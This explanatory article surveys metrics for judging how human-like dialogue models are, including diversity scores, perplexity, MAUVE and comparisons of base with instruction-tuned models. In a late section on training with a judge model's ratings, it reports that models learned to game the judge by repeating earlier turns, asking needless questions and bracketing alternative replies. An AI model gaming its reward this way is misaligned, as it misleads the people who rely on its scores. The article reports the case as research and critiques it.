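Self-BLEU falls as diversity rises, unlike distinct-n and entropy. The 100 copies of "i do not know" have a self-BLEU of 1. Because BLEU usually counts sequences of up to four words, self-BLEU also rises when replies share a template, such as "that sounds like a great" followed by a different noun each time.

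Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of replies, since each reply has more others to overlap with. *Texygen* does not make clear how many sentences to use, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes, and the latter uses 1,000. Self-BLEU is also slow to compute for large sets, because 1,000 replies require nearly a million comparisons.

### Variety of meaning

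The scores above count words, so they rate a model as varied if it says "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" in turn. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives these phrases as examples of diverse but uninformative replies.

One way to measure variety of meaning is to compute an embedding for each whole reply and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so a low average means high diversity.

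Stasaski and Hearst instead use natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). They run the classifier on every pair of replies in both directions, adding 1 for each contradiction, 0 for each neutral pair and −1 for each entailment. In their example, three people reply to a remark about hating hand-me-downs as a child. The replies make six ordered pairs, of which two are contradictions, three are neutral and one is an entailment, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A second version multiplies each 1 or −1 by the classifier's confidence.

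They tested the measures on two datasets of replies to Reddit conversations. In one, a model wrote ten replies per conversation, with decoder settings that made them more or less random. In the other, people wrote five replies per conversation with either similar or different meanings, but always with varied wording. The table shows how well each measure ranked the sets of replies by intended diversity (Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

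| Measure | Model replies, randomness varied | Human replies, meaning varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence embeddings (Sent-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Inference, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n tracked the decoder's randomness even better than human raters did, but it was poor at detecting differences in meaning. The inference measure detected them about as well as the raters did, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of the sentence embeddings, so the test does not show which of the two measures is better.

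Contradiction is a narrow measure of difference. "I have to work" and "I've got tickets for the opera" are different answers to an invitation, but they do not contradict each other, so the pair scores 0. However, counting neutral pairs as diverse lowered the correlation on the human replies to 0.24. Measures of meaning are also likely to be unreliable for backchannels such as "uh-huh", which have almost no content to contradict.

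### How the amount of text changes the score

Distinct-n falls as text gets longer, even when the source stays the same, because common words repeat and new ones become rarer. Suppose a program draws words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 30,522. After 1,000 draws it will have produced about 984 different words, a distinct-1 of 0.98. After 100,000 draws it will have produced about 29,400, a distinct-1 of 0.29. A model that writes long replies will therefore score lower than one that chooses words the same way but writes short replies.

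Type counts have the opposite fault, because they rise with the amount of text. Suppose people use ten common fillers, which make up 96% of the total, and forty rare ones that each occur once in a thousand fillers. A sample of 100 fillers will contain about 14 types, and a sample of 5,000 nearly all 50. An evaluator who compares a few hundred model replies with a large human corpus could conclude that the model has a poor range of fillers when only the sample sizes differ.

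Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words by the number that random drawing would be expected to produce. If the vocabulary has V words, the chance that one draw misses a given word is (V − 1)/V, and the chance that all C draws miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C], and

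EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

where N is the number of different words in the output and C is the total number of tokens. The random program above scores about 1 at any length. Real speakers do not use all words equally often, but an exact expectation would require the probability that each word never appears, which is hard to compute. Liu, Sabour and colleagues assumed that the real expectation is roughly proportional to the one for random drawing.

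In a test of the correction, crowd workers rated the diversity of groups of 15 replies from ten dialogue-generation methods on DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the ratings rose from 0.42 for distinct-1 to 0.62 for EAD on DailyDialog, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on OpenSubtitles. Two of the methods had the same distinct-1 on DailyDialog, 2.35%, but their replies averaged 8.7 and 9.9 tokens. The method with longer replies had a higher EAD (5.23% against 4.80%), and the raters also found its replies more diverse (5.35 out of 10 against 5.08).

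This evidence is fairly weak. It covers only ten methods, and the instructions told raters to allow for the difficulty of adding new words in a longer text, so their ratings already partly corrected for length. EAD also still fell with length on Twitter data.

The correction also does very little for small samples. With a vocabulary of 30,522, it lowers the denominator from 400 to 397 for 400 tokens and from 4,000 to about 3,750 for 4,000 tokens, but the distinct-1 of real text drops a good deal between those two sizes. It is safer to draw several random samples of the same number of tokens from the model's replies and from people's, and average the scores for each. The same method works for type counts if each sample contains the same number of fillers.

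### More variety is not more human

Random words get almost the best possible score on every measure of how varied the wording is. A 400-word sample from the random program has a distinct-1 of about 0.99 and a self-BLEU close to 0. People's wording is less varied than that, so the target, as with filler rates, is the value for people's replies in the same contexts.

Researchers have often ignored this and simply tried to raise the score. Jiang, Ren and colleagues, whose training method gave common words less weight, stopped training when distinct-1 no longer improved, without comparing it with a human value. Li and colleagues found a case where higher diversity went with worse replies. Their method favours replies suited to the particular message over those that would suit any message. On Twitter conversations it reached a distinct-2 of 0.270, against 0.351 and 0.358 for two older systems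 based on machine translation, but in a sample of 1,000 conversations judges preferred its replies to those of both. The judges had been told to favour specific replies, so this was not a test of human-likeness, but it shows that distinct-2 can rank systems in the opposite order to people.

### Temperature

The easiest way to increase diversity is to raise the sampling temperature, a number T that controls how random the choice of each token is. The decoder raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, a lower one favours likely tokens more strongly, and a higher one spreads the choices more evenly. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three tokens become 42%, 32% and 26%.

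A higher temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely, and there are usually thousands of them. Suppose that at some point in a reply one token makes sense and has a probability of 0.9, while 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. The chance of sampling an unsuitable token is 10% at T = 1, 34% at T = 1.2 and 1% at T = 0.8. Each later token carries a similar risk, so at high temperatures long replies soon become incoherent.

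A small change in temperature can take a model's output from more varied than human text to less varied. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) extends Holtzman and colleagues' test, in which GPT-2 Large continues web articles. Human text had a self-BLEU of 0.31 and a perplexity of 13.19. Sampling at T = 1 gave 0.28 and 23.53, which is more varied and much less predictable than human text. Sampling at T = 0.9 gave 0.35 and 10.60, which is less varied and more predictable. The texts are not dialogue, but temperature works the same way in any model that samples its tokens.

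Comparing models at a single setting can therefore be misleading. Zhu and colleagues complained that some new models shifted the balance between quality and diversity without improving both. Suppose judges find 90% of model A's replies sensible at a distinct-2 of 0.30, and 80% of model B's at 0.40. We can't tell which model is better, because A may have run at a lower temperature. If we raise A's temperature until its distinct-2 is also 0.40 and 86% of its replies are still sensible, A is better than B at that level of diversity.

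Evaluators should run each system at several temperatures and plot quality against diversity. A system whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on how much diversity is needed. Evaluators can judge human-likeness by how close each curve comes to the point for human replies.

### Uniform replies from instruction-tuned models

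Most current models have been further trained to follow instructions and act as helpful assistants. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that such models give rather similar replies, though the studies disagree on how strong the evidence is.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chats, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They used a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's 50 replies to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models, and two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto. A sampling method designed for diversity, at a temperature of 2, still left 61.2% of pairs above 0.8.

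A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random pairs of replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues give that figure only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison. Using replies from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity between replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the replies by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and format, but the share of pairs above 0.8 in the original study was still two to three times as high.

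Neither study compares models' replies with human replies to the same requests, so neither shows that models' replies are less varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of replies from crowd workers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river. In a newer group of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the replies made this comparison. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people given the same request might use it nearly as often.

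Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the wording of the request affects how varied the replies are. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the replies that had a clear idea. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the gain was partly in how the replies were worded.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did have a human comparison, and their task was closer to dialogue. Each model received a short summary of what a user wanted and wrote the user's opening message to an assistant. For 2,000 messages per model, they compared the words in each pair of messages using the Jaccard index:

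J = number of words in both messages / number of words in either message

Each distinct word counts once. "Can you write a poem" and "write a poem about rain" share three of their seven words, so J is 0.43. The reported score rises with diversity, so it is presumably 100 × (1 − J), averaged over pairs.

| Writer of the opening messages | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| People | 94.0 |
| UserLM-8B, trained on real users' messages | 94.6 |
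| USP-8B, trained on real users' messages | 94.4 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, prompted to act as a user | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a user | 66.1 |

Messages from two people shared about 6% of their words on average, while two messages from GPT-4o shared about 26%. Length may account for part of the gap, because longer messages are more likely to share words such as "the" and "to".

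Assistant training seems to be one cause of the uniformity. Naous and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on users' messages starting from its instruction-tuned version, and the score was 89.0 instead of 94.6. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the difference was smaller (89.0 against 90.9).

They also measured multi-response diversity by simulating ten conversations for each of 65 maths and programming tasks. The average difference in wording between conversations about the same task was 0.71 for UserLM-8B and 0.40 for GPT-4o. There was no human figure for this test, so it doesn't show whether UserLM-8B is as varied as people are. The researchers had also blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, because UserLM-8B began so many messages with them, and discarded messages that exactly repeated an earlier one. A model can therefore match people on the average overlap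 between messages and still start far too many of them in the same way.

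## Perplexity: how predictable the replies are

Perplexity measures how probable a text is according to a language model, so calculating it requires a model as well as the text of the replies. Frequency and diversity scores require only the text. Researchers use the word "perplexity" for three different measurements, and a low value is desirable in only one of them.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

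Suppose a person replies "I think so", and a model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, each based on the context and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole reply is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. Longer replies nearly always have lower probabilities, so a fair comparison needs an average per token. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.215, and perplexity is its inverse, about 4.6. A model choosing evenly among 4.6 tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

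Programs work with logarithms, because the product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small to store. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T after a context c,

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(NLL)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) in the example is (0.69 + 2.30 + 1.61) / 3 = 1.53, and exp(1.53) is again about 4.6. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every token a probability of 1. Perplexity has no upper limit, and a single token with a probability of 0 makes it infinite.

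Evaluators have to decide how to combine replies. Suppose one reply is the single token "yeah" with a probability of 0.25, a perplexity of 4, and another has nine tokens and a perplexity of 2. The average of the two perplexities is 3, but pooling all ten tokens gives 2.1, because the long reply supplies nine of them. Pooling is the usual method, and it can hide poor predictions of short replies such as backchannels. (Selected-token perplexity, which covers only a chosen set of tokens such as fillers, avoids this.)

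Perplexity also depends on whether the marker that ends a turn is counted. If a model gives "yeah" a probability of 0.4 and stopping there a probability of 0.1, the perplexity of the reply is 2.5 without the marker and 5 with it. A person's "yeah" is often the whole turn, so leaving out the marker can hide a model's tendency to carry on.

### Models with different tokenisers

A second model might also give "I think so" a probability of 0.01 but have a tokeniser that splits the reply into five tokens. Its perplexity is then 0.01^(−1/5), or about 2.5, against 4.6 for the first model, although both predicted the reply equally well. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text, explains that models with larger vocabularies also tend to have higher perplexities per token because they spread their probability over more tokens.

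The safest comparison is between models that share a tokeniser, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. For other models, evaluators can divide by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokeniser. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends words or bytes, and the most common choice is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / bytes = log₂(perplexity) × tokens / bytes

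"I think so" takes up ten bytes, so both models score 6.64 / 10 = 0.66.

Bits per byte is not completely neutral either. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability. Each token then costs log₂ V bits, and

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel out. Among models that had learned nothing, the score on English web text was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which allowed tokens to span several words, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The effect may be smaller in trained models, but a narrow lead in bits per byte is weak evidence that one family of models predicts what people write better than another.

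### Three measurements called perplexity

| Text scored | Scoring model | What a low value means | Value for a human-like model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's real replies | The model under test | The model gave high probability to what people said | As low as possible |
| The model's own replies | The model under test | The model kept to tokens it rated as likely | Its value for people's replies |
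| The model's replies | An outside model | The replies are ordinary by the outside model's standard | The outside model's value for people's replies |

A lower perplexity on people's real replies is always better, but even a perfect model cannot reach 1 because the replies vary. For example, the phone listeners said "uh-huh" 50% of the time, "yeah" 30% and "oh really" 20%. If each reply counts as one item, the best model gives the replies exactly those probabilities, and its perplexity is 2^1.49, or about 2.8. A model that is certain of "uh-huh" gives "yeah" a probability of 0, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it matches the real reply more often than any other model.

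The gap between a model's NLL and the lowest possible NLL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the human distribution and Q the model's. It is 0 only when the two are the same, which makes human-text perplexity a measure of distribution match. In real conversation nobody knows the lowest possible value, so a perplexity of 5 does not by itself show how far a model is from people.

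Human-text perplexity also involves no generated text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that it therefore cannot measure how likely people would be to write what a model generates. A model has the same human-text perplexity whether it writes its replies by sampling or by greedy decoding, which may produce endless loops.

Perplexity also depends on what information the model is given about the speaker. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), most of the improvement in perplexity on real customers' replies in marketing conversations came from fine-tuning with profiles of the customer and the business. Naous and colleagues found that UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 14.92 on users' messages from PRISM, a corpus of chats with AI models, and 7.42 when it also received a summary of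 what the user wanted. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the whole conversations, including the messages to be predicted, so the summaries may have revealed some of the content of those messages.

Low perplexity on a model's own replies shows only that the model chose tokens to which it assigned high probability, which often means that its replies vary little. The relevant comparison is with the same model's perplexity on people's replies.

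Scoring replies with an outside language model allows comparison of systems whose own probabilities are unavailable. But an outside model that has mostly read encyclopaedia articles will rate "uh, yeah, I mean, sort of" as improbable, whether a person or a system produced it. The average can also hide opposite faults. If half of a system's tokens are in bland replies with a perplexity of 3 and half are in garbled ones with a perplexity of 50, the pooled value is 12.2, almost the same as the 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human web text using GPT-2 Large.

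### Why the most predictable text is unlike human text

In that test, greedy decoding produced text far more predictable than human writing, and most of it was stuck in loops. Holtzman and colleagues offered an explanation for each of these findings.

Human text rarely stays highly probable for several tokens in a row, because people keep switching to less likely words that carry more information. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a basic property of language. The philosopher Paul Grice had argued that speakers avoid stating the obvious, and a text made of the most probable words would mostly state the obvious.

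GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability if it had already occurred, and each repetition raised the probability again. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly chosen ones. A decoder that always takes the most probable token therefore cannot get out of a loop.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers rated replies on a five-point scale. A reply's probability predicted its quality over most of the range, but the most probable replies were often repetitive or nonsensical, which the paper calls the likelihood trap. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found that repetition varied almost linearly with log-perplexity, and built a decoder that holds perplexity at a chosen value.

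Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human when its information content, −log p, is close to the average for the language. They estimated the average for each story prompt by sampling 100 stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and asked people to rate stories from several decoding methods. Human stories and the top-rated generated ones clustered around the average, while poorly rated ones mostly had far less information. The evidence comes from stories and news summaries, and the pattern may differ in dialogue, where a highly predictable "yeah" is often what a person would say.

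Newer models loop less, but the problem remains. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models. Models that write out long reasoning still looped on competition mathematics problems at low temperature, and smaller ones looped more. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the 32-billion-parameter model whose answers it was trained on. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's answers were still longer than the large one's.

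Spoken dialogue models have the same trouble with everyday words. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time. The words they repeated most were short, common ones such as "of" and "you", and backchannels such as "yeah" and "okay". When a model fell into a repetitive loop, the dominant word had usually become more frequent beforehand. When the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the model said it again within the next 20 seconds. It did so more often the more times they had inserted the word.

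Models trained on human ratings may not follow the older pattern. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes that this training pushes them to produce only text that a reward model scores highly, so their probabilities no longer reflect human text alone.

### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

Kang and colleagues used perplexity to test whether assistant training makes models worse at imitating people. They paired base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions, using the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Comparing each pair isolates the effect of the training and avoids the tokeniser problem, since both models split text in the same way. The tuned Qwen3 models also write out reasoning.

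The conversations came from five corpora:

- Reddit threads (1,024 contexts)
- WildChat, a corpus of chats with ChatGPT (1,024)
- LMSYS-Chat-1M, chats with various AI models (1,024)
- MultiWOZ, in which people look for restaurants, hotels and the like with a human helper (807)
- DialOp, in which two people plan a trip (306)

Each model generated eight continuations per context. Base models received the plain transcript up to the speaker's label, and tuned models received an instruction to continue the conversation as the user.

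Kang and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned the human distribution should give people's replies and its own samples about the same perplexity, because both are drawn from that distribution. The table shows two of the six pairs in their full results.

| Corpus | Model | Base: people's replies | Base: own replies | Tuned: people's replies | Tuned: own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
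| Reddit | Mistral 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Reddit | Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| WildChat | Mistral 24B | 3.6 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| WildChat | Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral 24B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| LMSYS | Qwen2.5 14B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| MultiWOZ | Mistral 24B | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 6.3 | 20.1 | 1.7 |
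| DialOp | Mistral 24B | 10.9 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| DialOp | Qwen2.5 14B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 57.3 | 2.5 |

In all 30 comparisons (six model pairs on five corpora), the base model gave people's replies a lower perplexity than its tuned version did. The gap was small for Mistral and very large for Qwen3. On Reddit comments, Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had a perplexity of 86, compared with 13 for its base version. In 27 of the 30 comparisons, the tuned model's own replies had a lower perplexity than people's, by a factor of up to 42.

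Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to parity, which is true only by comparison with the tuned models. On four of the corpora, all six base models gave their own replies a higher perplexity than people's, by a factor of up to 2.5. On DialOp, the four Qwen base models gave their own replies a lower perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues also found that generated text had a higher perplexity than human text when GPT-2 sampled without restriction, and thought that unlikely tokens led the model into contexts from which it could not recover. People's replies may also be more predictable because users often paste in or repeat earlier text, and because some of the Reddit threads may have been in the models' training data.

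Parity, meaning equal perplexity on people's text and on the model's own, supports the claim that the two distributions match only when perplexity on people's text is also low. A model that gives every token the same probability has perfect parity but writes gibberish. On Reddit, the tuned Mistral was closer to parity than its base version but predicted people's comments less well.

Naous and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the same corpus, WildChat. The base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98.29 on users' messages, and the instruction-tuned version had 26.19. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kang and colleagues reported 4.3 for the base version and 5.3 for the instruction-tuned version. The models are closely related, so the difference probably comes from the set-up. Kang and colleagues left out the opening turns, which have no earlier conversation to help predict them, and wrote the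 context as an ordinary transcript, which suits a base model. The perplexity of human text therefore depends heavily on the prompt, even with the same corpus and nearly the same model.

A small separate study, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B on conversations about writing tasks. The base model's simulated users diverged less from real ones on all three measures (0.554 against 0.597 on one of them). This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' results, but the study covers only one pair of models and one task.

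### MAUVE: comparing two sets of replies

Perplexity scores tokens one at a time. Kang and colleagues added MAUVE, a score from Pillutla and colleagues that compares a whole set of generated texts with a whole set of human ones. It works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every text in both sets.
2. Group all the embeddings into clusters, so that similar texts fall together.
3. Find the share of the human texts in each cluster (P) and the share of the model's texts (Q).
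4. Mix the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
5. For each λ, plot the point with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant.
6. Measure the area under the resulting curve.

The first coordinate falls when the model writes things that people rarely say, and the second falls when people say things that the model rarely writes. The area is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical and close to 0 when they hardly overlap.

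If each of the phone listeners' three replies is a cluster and the model always says "uh-huh", then R at λ = ½ is 75% "uh-huh", 15% "yeah" and 10% "oh really". With c = 1, the point is (0.75, 0.87), while a perfect model's would be (1, 1).

All six base models scored 0.96 or 0.97 on Reddit, and all but Llama scored 0.95 to 0.97 on WildChat and LMSYS, where Llama scored 0.86 and 0.82. Tuned models scored 0.41 to 0.90 on these corpora, each below its base version. The two task corpora were harder. On DialOp the base models scored 0.46 to 0.64 and the tuned ones 0.08 to 0.49. On MultiWOZ the two tuned Qwen2.5 models slightly outscored their base versions (0.75 against 0.71 for the larger one), even though the larger one's perplexity on people's replies was 20, four times its base version's.

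MAUVE does not show whether a reply suits its context, because Kang and colleagues embedded only the replies. Shuffling a model's replies among the contexts would leave the score unchanged. They also don't report a MAUVE score comparing one sample of human replies with another, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.96 and 1 is due to sampling.

### Variety and conversational function

Kang and colleagues measured multi-response diversity with several scores, including the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different replies a set contains. The score is exp(−Σ λᵣ ln λᵣ), where the λᵣ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, of the matrix of similarities between every pair of reply embeddings. For eight replies, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 8 if they are all unrelated.

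On Reddit, the base models scored 6.2 to 6.5 and the tuned ones 3.3 to 5.1. The base version had the higher Vendi score in all 30 comparisons. Scores that count words mostly agreed. One exception was on WildChat, where the tuned Mistral had a distinct-2 of 0.93 and its base version had 0.89.

Each context has only one real reply, so there is no human diversity score to compare with, and a Vendi score of 6.3 could be about right or too high. Removing duplicate replies before scoring also inflates the distinct-2 of repetitive models. If a model writes the same sentence eight times, only one copy is scored, and its distinct-2 is 1, the best possible score, unless a word pair recurs within the sentence.

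The results on what replies do in a conversation are more mixed. For MultiWOZ, a classifier labelled each generated turn with its dialogue acts, such as "request", "inform" or "thank". Kang and colleagues used the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower means closer, to compare how often single acts and sequences of two or three turns occurred in human and generated replies. For single turns, three of the six tuned models were closer to people than their base versions were. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, scored 0.175 before tuning and 0.119 after. For sequences of three turns, four of the six base models were closer than their tuned versions, but often only slightly, as with Mistral (0.330 before tuning and 0.346 after). Differences this small could partly reflect classifier errors, since the classifier agreed exactly with the human labels on only 88.6% of real turns.

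The DialOp result is clearer. Each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, and a language model marked which ones each turn expressed. People expressed 0.9 preferences per turn, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. When the travel planner opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the person and the base model both said they were well and thanked the planner, but the tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Some of the gap comes from the marking, because tuned models tended to copy the list's wording, which makes preferences easier to spot.

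Kang and colleagues also tried a tandem system, in which a base model generates several candidates and a tuned model picks one without changing it. It had the lowest divergence for three-turn sequences (0.280), and on Reddit it kept most of the base model's variety, with a Vendi score of 5.4 to 5.6. Its MAUVE score on MultiWOZ was 0.87 with Mistral as the base model but 0.40 with Qwen3. It has no perplexity score because picking a candidate does not assign probabilities to tokens.

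### Training a model to predict real replies

If low perplexity on human text means that a model predicts people well, training directly for it should produce more human-like replies. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on DailyDialog. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies, a method that adds written reasoning, and the training on a judge model's ratings that raised the score but not the quality. The table gives the mean log-probability of the real replies, the perplexity it implies if the mean is per token, and the share of comparisons each version won against the real reply.

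| Version | Mean log-probability | Perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real replies | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Trained with latent reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |
| Trained on a judge's ratings | −4.4 | 81 | 0% |
| Trained on a judge's ratings, with reasoning | −10.2 | about 27,000 | 0% |

In the latent reasoning method, the model writes a private line of reasoning z before it predicts the reply y to a context x. The probability of the reply is an average over all possible lines of reasoning,

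p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | x) dz

which is impractical to compute. Gandhi and colleagues used the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(y | x) ≥ average of log p(y | x, z) over sampled z

and trained the model to raise the right-hand side. Each step makes the real reply more probable after the sampled reasoning, and makes a line of reasoning more probable if it predicted the real reply better than the others in a group of 16. No judge is involved.

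The bound can be loose. Suppose two equally likely lines of reasoning assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002 to the real reply. Its true probability is 0.101, with a logarithm of −2.3, but the average of the logarithms is −3.9. If the researchers used this average for the table, −1.24 understates how well the reasoning model predicts people's replies. The −10.2 may also exaggerate how badly the judge-trained model predicts them, because reasoning that settles on one reply leaves little probability for any other.

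The win rates come from two annotators' blind comparisons on 100 contexts per version. The annotators chose the more appropriate reply or declared a tie, and a tie seems to have counted as half a win, judging by the percentages. Each rate is uncertain by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points either way. The judge-trained versions are clearly worse than the others, and the gain from training on real replies is probably genuine, but the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% is too small to show that reasoning improves people's ratings.

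Gandhi and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates from DailyDialog, where Wen and colleagues found many test items that also occur in the training data. Memorised replies have log-probabilities near 0, which raises the average, and annotators can also judge them a tie. The untrained model does not have this advantage, so part of the improvement may come from memorisation.

Gandhi and colleagues' examples do show that the replies differ in how much sense they make. In one dialogue, a child has a rash, and the mother's real reply is that she had better take the child to the doctor. The fine-tuned model replied "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. The reasoning model offered to call the doctor and stay at home. But this is one of only two selected examples, and the other is about a lost cat.

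The judge's ratings failed even though Gandhi and colleagues had checked them. They first had people score 50 samples for intention, style, similarity of meaning and completeness of information. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, so they dropped those two criteria and kept the other two, for which the correlations were above 0.5. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so they used another copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, chosen because its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 on 100 samples.

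Two correlations of 0.5 do not guarantee any agreement between the small judge and people, because the judge's correlation with people could still be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The check also used ordinary replies, whereas training favours replies that score well. The trained models learned to repeat earlier turns word for word, ask needless questions and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. The tricks worked less well on Claude, so a stronger judge might have done better.

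### Perplexity and human ratings

The best-known evidence that perplexity tracks human judgment comes from Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained it on 40 billion words of social media conversations. Crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the context. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentages of replies marked sensible and specific. People scored 86%, and the best version of the plain model, which had a perplexity of 10.2 on people's replies, scored 72%.

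Across versions of Meena, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA when crowd workers chatted freely with the bot, and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 contexts. The result was surprising because earlier studies had found that automatic scores such as BLEU correlated poorly with human judgments. SSA measures human-likeness only indirectly, but it correlated strongly with crowd workers' judgments of whether replies looked human (R² = 0.96 across several chatbots and people).

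The versions differed in size, architecture and length of training, but they shared the same training data, a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and the same decoding method. Perplexity therefore varied mainly with how well each version had learned the same material, and better learning also made the replies more sensible. Models from different families differ in all these respects, so there are several reasons why the link might fail between them:

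- Their tokenisers may differ, so their perplexities per token are not comparable.
- Their decoding may differ. Adiwardana and colleagues raised Meena's SSA from 72% to 79% by tuning the decoding and adding a filter, neither of which changes the model's perplexity on people's replies.
- Assistant training can push the two measures in opposite directions. It raised perplexity on people's replies in every pair that Kang and colleagues tested, but it also teaches models to give sensible, relevant answers, which SSA rewards.

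Adiwardana and colleagues were unsure whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. Even among versions of a single model, a given change in perplexity can go with very different changes in ratings. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the win rate fell from 36.5% to zero as log-probability fell from −3.56 to −4.4, but it rose by less than 11 points as log-probability rose much further, from −3.56 to −1.72.

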